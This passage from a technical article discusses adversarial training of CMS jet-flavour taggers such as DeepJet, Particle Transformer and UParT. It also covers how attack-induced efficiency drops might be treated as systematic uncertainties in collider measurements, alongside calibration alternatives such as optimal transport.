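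A tagger can also agree better with data because it uses less information. A tagger that gave every jet the same score would have zero divergence between data and simulation. DeepJet's nominal AUC fell only slightly, but it may have lost the information that the simulation gets wrong. To test this, physicists could stop ordinary training early, when the network has the same nominal AUC as the adversarially trained one, and compare both with data. This network would be a fairer baseline than a fully trained ordinary one, because less trained networks resist attack better.

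### Why CMS changed the attack

CMS's next taggers use the Particle Transformer, a transformer that also takes in quantities calculated for pairs of particles, such as their combined mass. De Moor (2024), in *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm*, found that FGSM training did not work for this network. It led to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes nearly perfect against the attack used in training while its resistance to other attacks collapses. Accuracy on nominal jets also fell, and changing the attack strength or the learning rate did not help.

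Catastrophic overfitting matters for the earlier results as well, because a network with this problem would do very well in a test that used only FGSM. De Moor did not see it in DeepJet, but because it can happen, a tagger trained against a single-step attack also needs to be tested against other kinds of attack.

FGSM also shifts every input by the same amount, however much or little the network depends on it. De Moor's replacement, the Rectified Normed Gradient Method (R-NGM), keeps the relative sizes of the gradients:

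x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖

Here ‖∇ₓL‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients over all inputs. If three inputs have gradients of 3, 4 and 0.1, FGSM shifts each by ε, while R-NGM shifts them by about 0.6ε, 0.8ε and 0.02ε. The 2023 follow-up had proposed the same form of attack, partly because its shifts are harder for the network to predict than FGSM's, which are either +ε or −ε.

Values of ε are not comparable between the two methods. The R-NGM shifts always have a combined length of ε, so with 600 equally important inputs, each would move by ε/24. FGSM would move each by ε, and for small shifts it would raise the loss 24 times as much.

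An earlier version of the attack, NGM, also multiplies each shift by the spread of that input in the training data. R-NGM drops this factor because De Moor treats the gradient as a measure of an input's importance. But a gradient depends on the input's units. If a network received momentum in TeV instead of GeV, the gradient with respect to momentum would be 1,000 times as large, and the shift, converted back to GeV, would be a million times as large relative to the other inputs' shifts. R-NGM therefore makes sense only if preprocessing has put the inputs on comparable scales.

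De Moor also changed the training. Half of the updates use nominal jets and the ordinary loss. The other half use the loss

cross-entropy on attacked jets + λ · KL(nominal prediction, attacked prediction)

with λ = 1. The second term, adapted from a method called TRADES in image research, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attack has changed the network's probabilities. If the attack lowers a two-class score from 0.525 to 0.465, the term is 0.007. If it lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, the term is 0.37. The network thus has a reason to keep its answer stable as well as correct.

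Computing time determined much of this design. Training a Particle Transformer took about a day, and De Moor estimated that training with six-step PGD would take about a week, the longest run available. The half-and-half split was also a compromise to save time.

### Robustness of the CMS transformers in simulation

De Moor trained three Particle Transformers, one on nominal jets only, one with NGM and one with R-NGM. They performed equally well on nominal jets. Under FGSM, NGM and R-NGM attacks, both adversarially trained networks did better than the one trained only on nominal jets. The R-NGM network was generally the best, even against FGSM and NGM attacks.

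Nominal performance is equal partly because De Moor searched for the largest ε that did not reduce it and used that value. The result shows that some useful protection is available without visibly reducing nominal performance, but the chosen ε was not based on the size of real simulation errors. De Moor acknowledges this and suggests that an ε matched to known errors, for instance in the impact parameters, might work better.

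The thesis also contains better evidence of flatness than the map of a single jet. De Moor measured the average length of the loss gradient over the whole test set, separately for three groups of inputs:

| Training | Charged particles | Neutral particles | Secondary vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.0588 | 0.0103 | 0.0013 |
| NGM | 0.0110 | 0.0152 | 0.0006 |
| R-NGM | 0.0059 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

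A secondary vertex is a point where a particle decayed some distance from the collision. R-NGM training reduced the gradients by factors of about 6 to 18. NGM training raised the gradient for neutral particles by almost half, which De Moor attributes to unsuitable scaling factors for those inputs.

Small gradients can also indicate gradient masking, so De Moor attacked the ordinary network and tested the two adversarially trained networks on the resulting jets. These transferred attacks did less harm than direct attacks on those two networks. This is good evidence against severe masking, which should have weakened the direct attacks enough to make the transferred ones more harmful by comparison. However, every attack in the comparison took a single step, and the transferred ones came from a network with quite different weaknesses. A multi-step attack on the R-NGM network could still find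 more damaging changes.

CMS trains its current tagger, the Unified Particle Transformer (UParT), with R-NGM at ε = 0.001. UParT also identifies strange jets and jets from tau particles, and estimates jet energies. De Moor trained a second UParT under the same conditions but without the attack. The two performed equally well on nominal jets, but the R-NGM version again withstood direct and transferred attacks better. In *UParT*, Sarkar (2024) shows the same advantage for a version retrained for collisions between lead nuclei. All of these results come from simulated jets.

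### The newer taggers in real collisions

De Moor reports two comparisons with data. The first uses RobustParT, an earlier Particle Transformer that CMS trained with NGM but without the Kullback–Leibler term. Its scale factors were not significantly better than those of ParticleNet, the previous CMS tagger, which was trained in the ordinary way. De Moor infers that the gain in robustness may have been too small compared with the errors in the simulation.

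That comparison cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two taggers have different designs. The Particle Transformer is a more powerful network and may rely more on details that the simulation gets wrong. Adversarial training could have offset any extra sensitivity and left the scale factors about the same, or it could have had no effect.

The second comparison is much better designed. De Moor ran the ordinary and R-NGM versions of UParT on collisions from 2022 that contained an electron, a muon and jets, and compared the distributions of their b-jet scores with simulation before calibration. At low scores, data and simulation agreed better for the R-NGM version. De Moor also stretched the high end of the scale with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which turns scores of 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.6 and 3.8, and again found better agreement for the R-NGM version.

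These results are promising, but De Moor presents them only as plots marked as work in progress, without quantifying the agreement or its uncertainty. Most jets in such events come from top quarks, so the plots also cover a narrower range than the three selections used for DeepJet. De Moor left open whether adversarial training improves calibration, pending the scale factors that CMS had yet to measure for UParT.

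Sarkar (2024), writing for CMS in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, nevertheless states as fact that adversarial training significantly improves UParT's robustness to errors in the simulation. But the paper's comparisons with data and scale factors for ordinary, narrow jets are for ParticleNet, so they don't test UParT. The comparisons do show why a more robust tagger would be useful, since ParticleNet's scores in data differ noticeably from those in simulation at the low end.

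The CMS Collaboration's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) makes a similar claim for the second version of UParT. This version has 5.7 million parameters, up from 2 million, and was trained on 70 million jets, up from 35 million. At a mistag rate of 0.1%, its b-jet efficiency in simulation rose from 71.8% to 73.4%. The note reports no attack on the new network and no comparison with collision data. The larger network may be more or less fragile than the first version, and its efficiency in simulation doesn't show which. A 2026 CMS overview again gives robustness as the purpose of UParT's adversarial training.

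CMS has commissioned UParT on real collisions, but measuring the effect of its adversarial training requires comparing it with a network that differs only in its training. De Moor's ordinary UParT is such a network, and the most direct test would be to measure scale factors for both versions on the same data.

Physicists would need to compare the taggers' efficiencies in data and the uncertainties on their scale factors, as well as check whether the scale factors moved closer to 1. Suppose the ordinary tagger accepts 70% of b-jets in simulation and has a scale factor of 0.95, while the adversarially trained one accepts 69% and has a scale factor of 0.98. Their efficiencies in data are 66.5% and 67.6%, so the second would be slightly better if both had the same background rate in data. But calibration already corrects the average error in both cases. Stein hoped adversarial training would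 reduce the uncertainties on the scale factors. If those uncertainties come mainly from the calibration method, such as the choice between Pythia and Herwig, a more robust tagger may not reduce them much.

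## From a measured drop to a systematic uncertainty

If an attack lowers a classifier's efficiency, physicists have to decide whether to count the drop as a systematic uncertainty on a measurement and how large that uncertainty should be. Flek and colleagues propose quoting the drop itself as the uncertainty, while Bechtle and colleagues would add an uncertainty only as a last resort.

### The two procedures

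In the three-classifier study, Flek and colleagues recommend the following steps:

1. Train the classifier on nominal events.
2. Set the allowed changes in advance from detector resolutions and reconstruction uncertainties, and attack the events within those limits.
3. Check that the histograms and pairwise correlations still agree within statistical uncertainties. As a further check, train another network to separate attacked events from nominal ones.
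4. Run the original classifier on the attacked events and quote the change in efficiency or AUC.

They call this change an envelope, a range the efficiency could cover if the assumed limits are right. They stress that it is not "a guaranteed bias in nature". A bias would be an actual error with a definite sign, which analysts could correct once they knew it.

CONSERVAttack changes the decision for 67.5% or 89% of events, so quoting its full effect as an uncertainty would make any measurement useless. Bechtle and colleagues first train a detector network and discard the attacked events it catches. They would then add no uncertainty if the remaining fooling ratio is within the known physical uncertainties and the detector flags the same fraction of events in real data as in simulation. If either condition fails, physicists should look for an overlooked difference between data and simulation.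 They should consider an extra uncertainty only if they find no physical cause, and the procedure gives no formula for its size.

A fooling ratio must be converted before it can be compared with a physical uncertainty, because the ratio counts changed decisions and the uncertainty describes a change in a result. Suppose a sample has 1,000 signal and 10,000 background events, and a classifier accepts 60% of the signal and 12.4% of the background. An attack then changes 5% of the decisions in each class, all from right to wrong. This 5% fooling ratio lowers the accepted signal by 8%, from 600 to 550 events, and raises the accepted background by 40%, from 1,240 to 1,740.

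A larger known uncertainty doesn't automatically cover a hidden error, even when both are in the same units. Independent uncertainties add in quadrature, so a hidden 1% raises a known 3% to only 3.2%, but a hidden 3% raises it to 4.2%. The reduced fooling ratio also applies only to analyses that discard the events their detector flags.

### What the drop does to a cross-section

A cross-section measures how often collisions produce a particular process. To find it, analysts count the accepted events N, subtract the expected background B, and divide by the efficiency ε and the integrated luminosity L, which measures the amount of collision data:

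σ = (N − B) / (ε · L)

The attack lowered the top-quark classifier's efficiency from 0.600 to 0.580, a relative change of 3.3%. Suppose the true cross-section is 10 picobarns, the data contain 100,000 top-quark events, and there is no background. If the real efficiency is 0.580, the classifier accepts 58,000 events. Analysts who divide by the simulated efficiency of 0.600 estimate 96,667 events and a cross-section of 9.67 picobarns, which is 3.3% too low. If their other uncertainties came to 4%, adding 3.3% in quadrature would raise the total to 5.2%.

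With background, the conversion is no longer this simple, because 0.580 is the efficiency at fixed background rejection, not at the threshold that unsuspecting analysts would keep using. At that old threshold, the efficiency might fall only to 0.590 while the accepted share of background rises from 12.4% to 13.0%. In the earlier bell-curve model, raising the threshold to restore the rejection would then bring the efficiency to about 0.58. The error on the cross-section depends on how much background there is:

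| Background events in the data | Accepted events | Background subtracted | Cross-section (picobarns) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,000 | 0 | 9.83 | −1.7% |
| 100,000 | 72,000 | 12,400 | 9.93 | −0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 189,000 | 124,000 | 10.83 | +8.3% |

The extra background at first makes up for some of the lost signal and then outweighs it, so a drop in efficiency at fixed rejection can't be used directly in the uncertainty on a cross-section. Analysts would have to repeat the whole measurement on attacked events, including any background estimate from control regions. Flek and colleagues leave the effect on event counts and fitted parameters to future work.

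### Why quote it at all

The usual list of uncertainties does not include errors in the relations among many inputs. In *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches*, Nachman (2019) called estimating such uncertainties the biggest challenge in using high-dimensional inputs, and noted that his section on them was short because the field needed new ideas. An attack at least provides a number, without requiring a second simulation program or real data.

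If a network withstands the attack, Nachman and Shimmin consider it reasonable to ignore simulation errors that nobody knows how to model. If it doesn't, they treat the drop only as a "(potentially weak) upper bound" on realistic errors. Because a more harmful attack may exist, they call the effect of this one a "lower bound for the upper bound". The 3.3% could therefore be smaller than the worst case within the assumed limits and still much larger than the real error. Flek and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but it is conservative only if the attack comes close to the worst case and the limits are wide enough.

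Interpreting the number also requires Nachman's distinction between a network that sorts events less well than it could and a result that is wrong. Training on an inaccurate simulation causes the first problem, which reduces sensitivity. The result is wrong only if the simulation gives the wrong rate at which the trained network accepts events. Physicists estimate that error by keeping the network fixed and varying the test events, as in the procedure above.

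The three-classifier study also suggests a different estimate, the relative difference in efficiency between the original and retrained networks on nominal test events. For the top-quark task, the efficiency is 0.600 for the original network, 0.603 after training on the mixture and 0.580 after training on attacked events alone. The estimate would be 0.5% or 3.3%, depending on the training set. Both networks' efficiencies could be simulated perfectly and still differ, so this difference is a poor measure of the bias of either.

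### How the shifts differ from detector errors

The attack uses each event's true label. If a signal event and a background event have identical inputs, the attack lowers the signal event's score and raises the background event's. A detector cannot do this, because its response depends on the particles that reach it, not on which process produced them.

Some simulation errors do depend on the class. Top quarks decay to bottom quarks, so an error in the simulated energies of b-jets would affect top-quark events much more than W-boson events. But such an error would affect similar jets in similar ways, whereas the attack changes each event separately, in a direction chosen to worsen its classification.

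Some attacks don't need the label. MiniFool, by Flek and colleagues, is one, but it also corrects some of the network's mistakes. Nachman and Shimmin's altering network is a better answer to the objection because it did much more damage with a single rule for all jets, but its training used labels and its limits were looser than those in the three-classifier study. Running a label-free attack under the newer limits would show how much of the 0.020 drop in efficiency remains.

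#### Scale and resolution

The most familiar detector errors are simpler than an attack. An energy-scale error multiplies all jet energies by nearly the same factor, and a resolution error makes the measured energies scatter more widely or more narrowly than in the simulation. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) notes that the experiment's energy calibrations for muons, electrons and jets rely on nearly Gaussian detector responses. Calibrating such a response only requires correcting its mean and width.

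Flek and colleagues criticise MiniFool for allowing shifts in one direction across a whole sample. They expect realistic errors to fluctuate around zero with no preferred direction. This describes resolution errors well but excludes scale errors, which do have a preferred direction. Shifts can also average to zero without being random. For example, an attack could raise the momentum in half of the events and lower it in the other half, using the harmful direction for each event.

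The procedure's measure of damage can also miss scale errors. Suppose an error lowers every score in the bell-curve model by 0.05 standard deviations. At a fixed threshold, the efficiency falls from 0.600 to 0.580 and the accepted background from 12.4% to 11.4%. Without background, the cross-section would again be 3.3% too low. Yet the AUC and the efficiency at fixed background rejection are unchanged. The attack therefore can't replace the standard scale uncertainties, and Flek and colleagues present it only as an addition to them.

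#### Resolution is not the same as uncertainty

The allowed changes may be too large to represent uncertainty about the detector. Nachman points out that mismeasuring a particle's momentum causes no uncertainty if the simulation models the mismeasurement well. The three-classifier study allowed changes of 2% in track momenta because that is a realistic resolution, but its simulated events already include measurement scatter.

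The systematic uncertainty from detector resolution depends on how well physicists know that resolution. If it is really 2.2% and the simulation uses 2.0%, the missing scatter is √(2.2² − 2.0²) = 0.9%. This is less than half of the assumed σ, and it shifts measurements in random directions. Errors in the theory of jets are separate, and detector resolution sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on them.

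### A worst case is not a standard deviation

In its 2025 calibration, the ATLAS Collaboration usually evaluates an uncertainty by varying the simulation up and down and taking half the difference between the two results. It generally treats this as one standard deviation, so if the errors are Gaussian, the true error should exceed it about 32% of the time.

An attack is designed to find the largest error within its limits, so the true error should rarely, if ever, be larger. Using 3.3% as a standard deviation would therefore overstate the uncertainty. If 3.3% were a strict maximum and all smaller errors were equally likely, the standard deviation would be 3.3%/√3 = 1.9%, and the total in the earlier example would be 4.4% instead of 5.2%. But there is no evidence that they are equally likely, and errors near the maximum are probably much rarer than small ones because random shifts mostly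 cancel.

Calling the drop an envelope is accurate, but it doesn't give analysts a width to use in a fit. The envelope also covers only one direction, because the attack always makes the classifier worse. Reversing the attack to make events easier to classify would provide the upward variation.

The safest choice is to publish the drop as a robustness check and leave it out of the combined uncertainty. Nachman and Shimmin plotted the effect of their attack alongside the effect of random shifts within the same limits. Reporting both lets readers compare a typical error with one designed to mislead the network.

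### Errors that calibration already corrects

For jet taggers, adding the drop to the uncertainty may count the same error twice. Suppose a tagger has an efficiency of 0.600 in simulation, but an unnoticed error makes it 0.580 in data. The calibration measures a scale factor of 0.967, analysts use the corrected efficiency, and the cross-section comes out right. If the scale factor is known to 1%, adding the 3.3% drop in quadrature would raise the uncertainty to about 3.5%, even though the calibration has already corrected the error.

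Calibration routinely removes errors of this size and larger. According to the ATLAS Collaboration, scale factors in data from the LHC's second run typically differ from 1 by less than 5% for b-jets, but corrections can reach 20% for charm jets and 50% for light jets.

But each scale factor is still an average over a calibration sample. If a hidden error lowers the efficiency by 3.3% in the calibration sample and by 4.3% in the signal region, applying the scale factor leaves an error of about 1%. Analysts could estimate this remaining error by applying the same label-free attack to both samples, then deriving the scale factor from the calibration sample and using it in the signal region. The remaining error would be a better candidate for an additional uncertainty than the full drop.

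The objection is weaker for classifiers of whole events, such as the top-quark network, when analysts take the efficiency directly from simulation, as they must when searching for a new particle.

### Can retraining reduce the quoted uncertainty?

After the top-quark network was trained on both nominal and attacked events, its efficiency was 0.010 ± 0.006 higher on attacked events than on nominal ones. An analyst who applied the first procedure to this network could claim that the 3.3% uncertainty had disappeared. But the stored attack targeted the original network, so to support that claim the analyst would need at least to test the retrained network against a new attack designed for it. Even this test might not be enough, as a related problem with theory uncertainties shows.

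In *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, Ghosh and Nachman (2021) studied classifiers trained to ignore a known difference between simulations, a technique called decorrelation. Their first classifier used seven quantities per jet to distinguish W boson jets from ordinary quark and gluon jets. They trained one version normally on Pythia and another against a second network, which was trained to identify from the classifier's output whether a jet came from Pythia or Herwig.

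At a signal efficiency of 10%, the background rejection differed between Pythia and Herwig by about 40% for the normal classifier and about 20% for the decorrelated one. Physicists often take this difference as the uncertainty, so decorrelation would halve their estimate. But the difference between Pythia and Sherpa, a third program that Ghosh and Nachman had kept out of the training, was nearly the same for both classifiers. The decorrelated classifier also lost some overall accuracy.

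Ghosh and Nachman found the same pattern in a second test, which separated events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and jets. The simulation stopped at the leading term of the theoretical calculation. Physicists usually estimate the effect of the missing terms by doubling and halving an arbitrary energy scale in the calculation. Decorrelation at least halved the classifier's sensitivity to this variation, and roughly halved its background rejection. But when they included the next term, the classifier's performance changed at least as much as it had without decorrelation, so decorrelation had reduced the estimate of the error without reducing the error itself.

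Unlike that technique, training on attacked events covers many directions of change instead of one difference between two programs, so it may well generalise better. But it has the same weakness if physicists use one kind of variation both to train the network and to set its uncertainty. To justify a smaller uncertainty, they would need to show an improvement on something the training never used, such as a third simulation program or calibration data. The comparisons of CMS taggers with real collisions are a test of this kind, though they don't yet show smaller uncertainties on the scale factors.

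Ghosh and Nachman advise against decorrelating theory uncertainties until physicists know all the separate sources of error. They give the same warning about other training methods that take uncertainties into account.

### Other ways to deal with an imperfect simulation

Comparing simulation programs is still the standard way to estimate errors in modeling jet formation, despite the weakness that the Sherpa result exposed. Each program is a serious attempt to describe nature, so the differences between programs are physically plausible, whereas the changes made by an attack may not be.

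*Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) proposes estimating the error from missing terms in theoretical calculations with parameters that represent the separate sources of error, instead of an arbitrary change of scale. Each parameter affects all predictions together, which determines how their errors are correlated. An attack, by contrast, can shift each event differently.

Another option is to make the classifier depend on an uncertain quantity instead of ignoring it. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (2021) describes a network that receives the quantity, such as the jet energy scale, as an additional input. Physicists train it on simulations with several values of the quantity. When they fit the data, the classifier changes with the fitted value, so they always use the best version for that value. Nachman expects this to work well for the energy scale, because varying it only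 requires recalculating the inputs, and less well for models of jet formation, because varying those requires rerunning the detector simulation. The method can't help with an error that nobody has identified.

ATLAS's 2025 calibration can correct such errors, at least for jets like those in its calibration sample. It uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The ATLAS Collaboration selected real collisions with an electron, a muon and two jets. Most of the jets in this sample are b-jets. The collaboration then trained neural networks to shift the tagger's bottom, charm and light-jet probabilities for simulated b-jets until their distribution matched the data. The shifts depend on the jet's transverse momentum. The corrected simulation agreed with the data at all four standard thresholds and for charm-tagging selections, whereas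 conventional scale factors need a new measurement for each selection.

The method was about as precise as conventional scale factors. However, it cannot yet determine the mixture of jet types from the same data, as the conventional fit does to reduce its uncertainties.

*Mind the Gap* (Algren, Golling and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea inside a classifier, to a layer with 128 values per jet. A second simulation, with 10–30% more scatter in the impact parameters and doubled energy scales in the calculation, took the place of real data. The two samples barely overlapped in this layer, so reweighting one sample's jets to match the other would have lost most of the statistical power. Moving the jets' values avoids this loss.

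After the correction, a separate network could still distinguish the two samples almost perfectly in that layer, but it did no better than guessing in the last hidden layer and the output. The remaining differences therefore had no visible effect on the classification. This suggests that how well a network can separate two samples is a poor guide to how much their differences matter to a classifier. The reverse happens in a successful attack, where input changes too small to notice alter the output.

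Both transport methods need real jets of a known type to learn the correction, and the version for internal layers has not been tested on collision data. A hypothetical particle has no real examples, so physicists still have to rely on simulated signal. An attack is one of the few ways to test how sensitive their classifier is to errors in that simulation.
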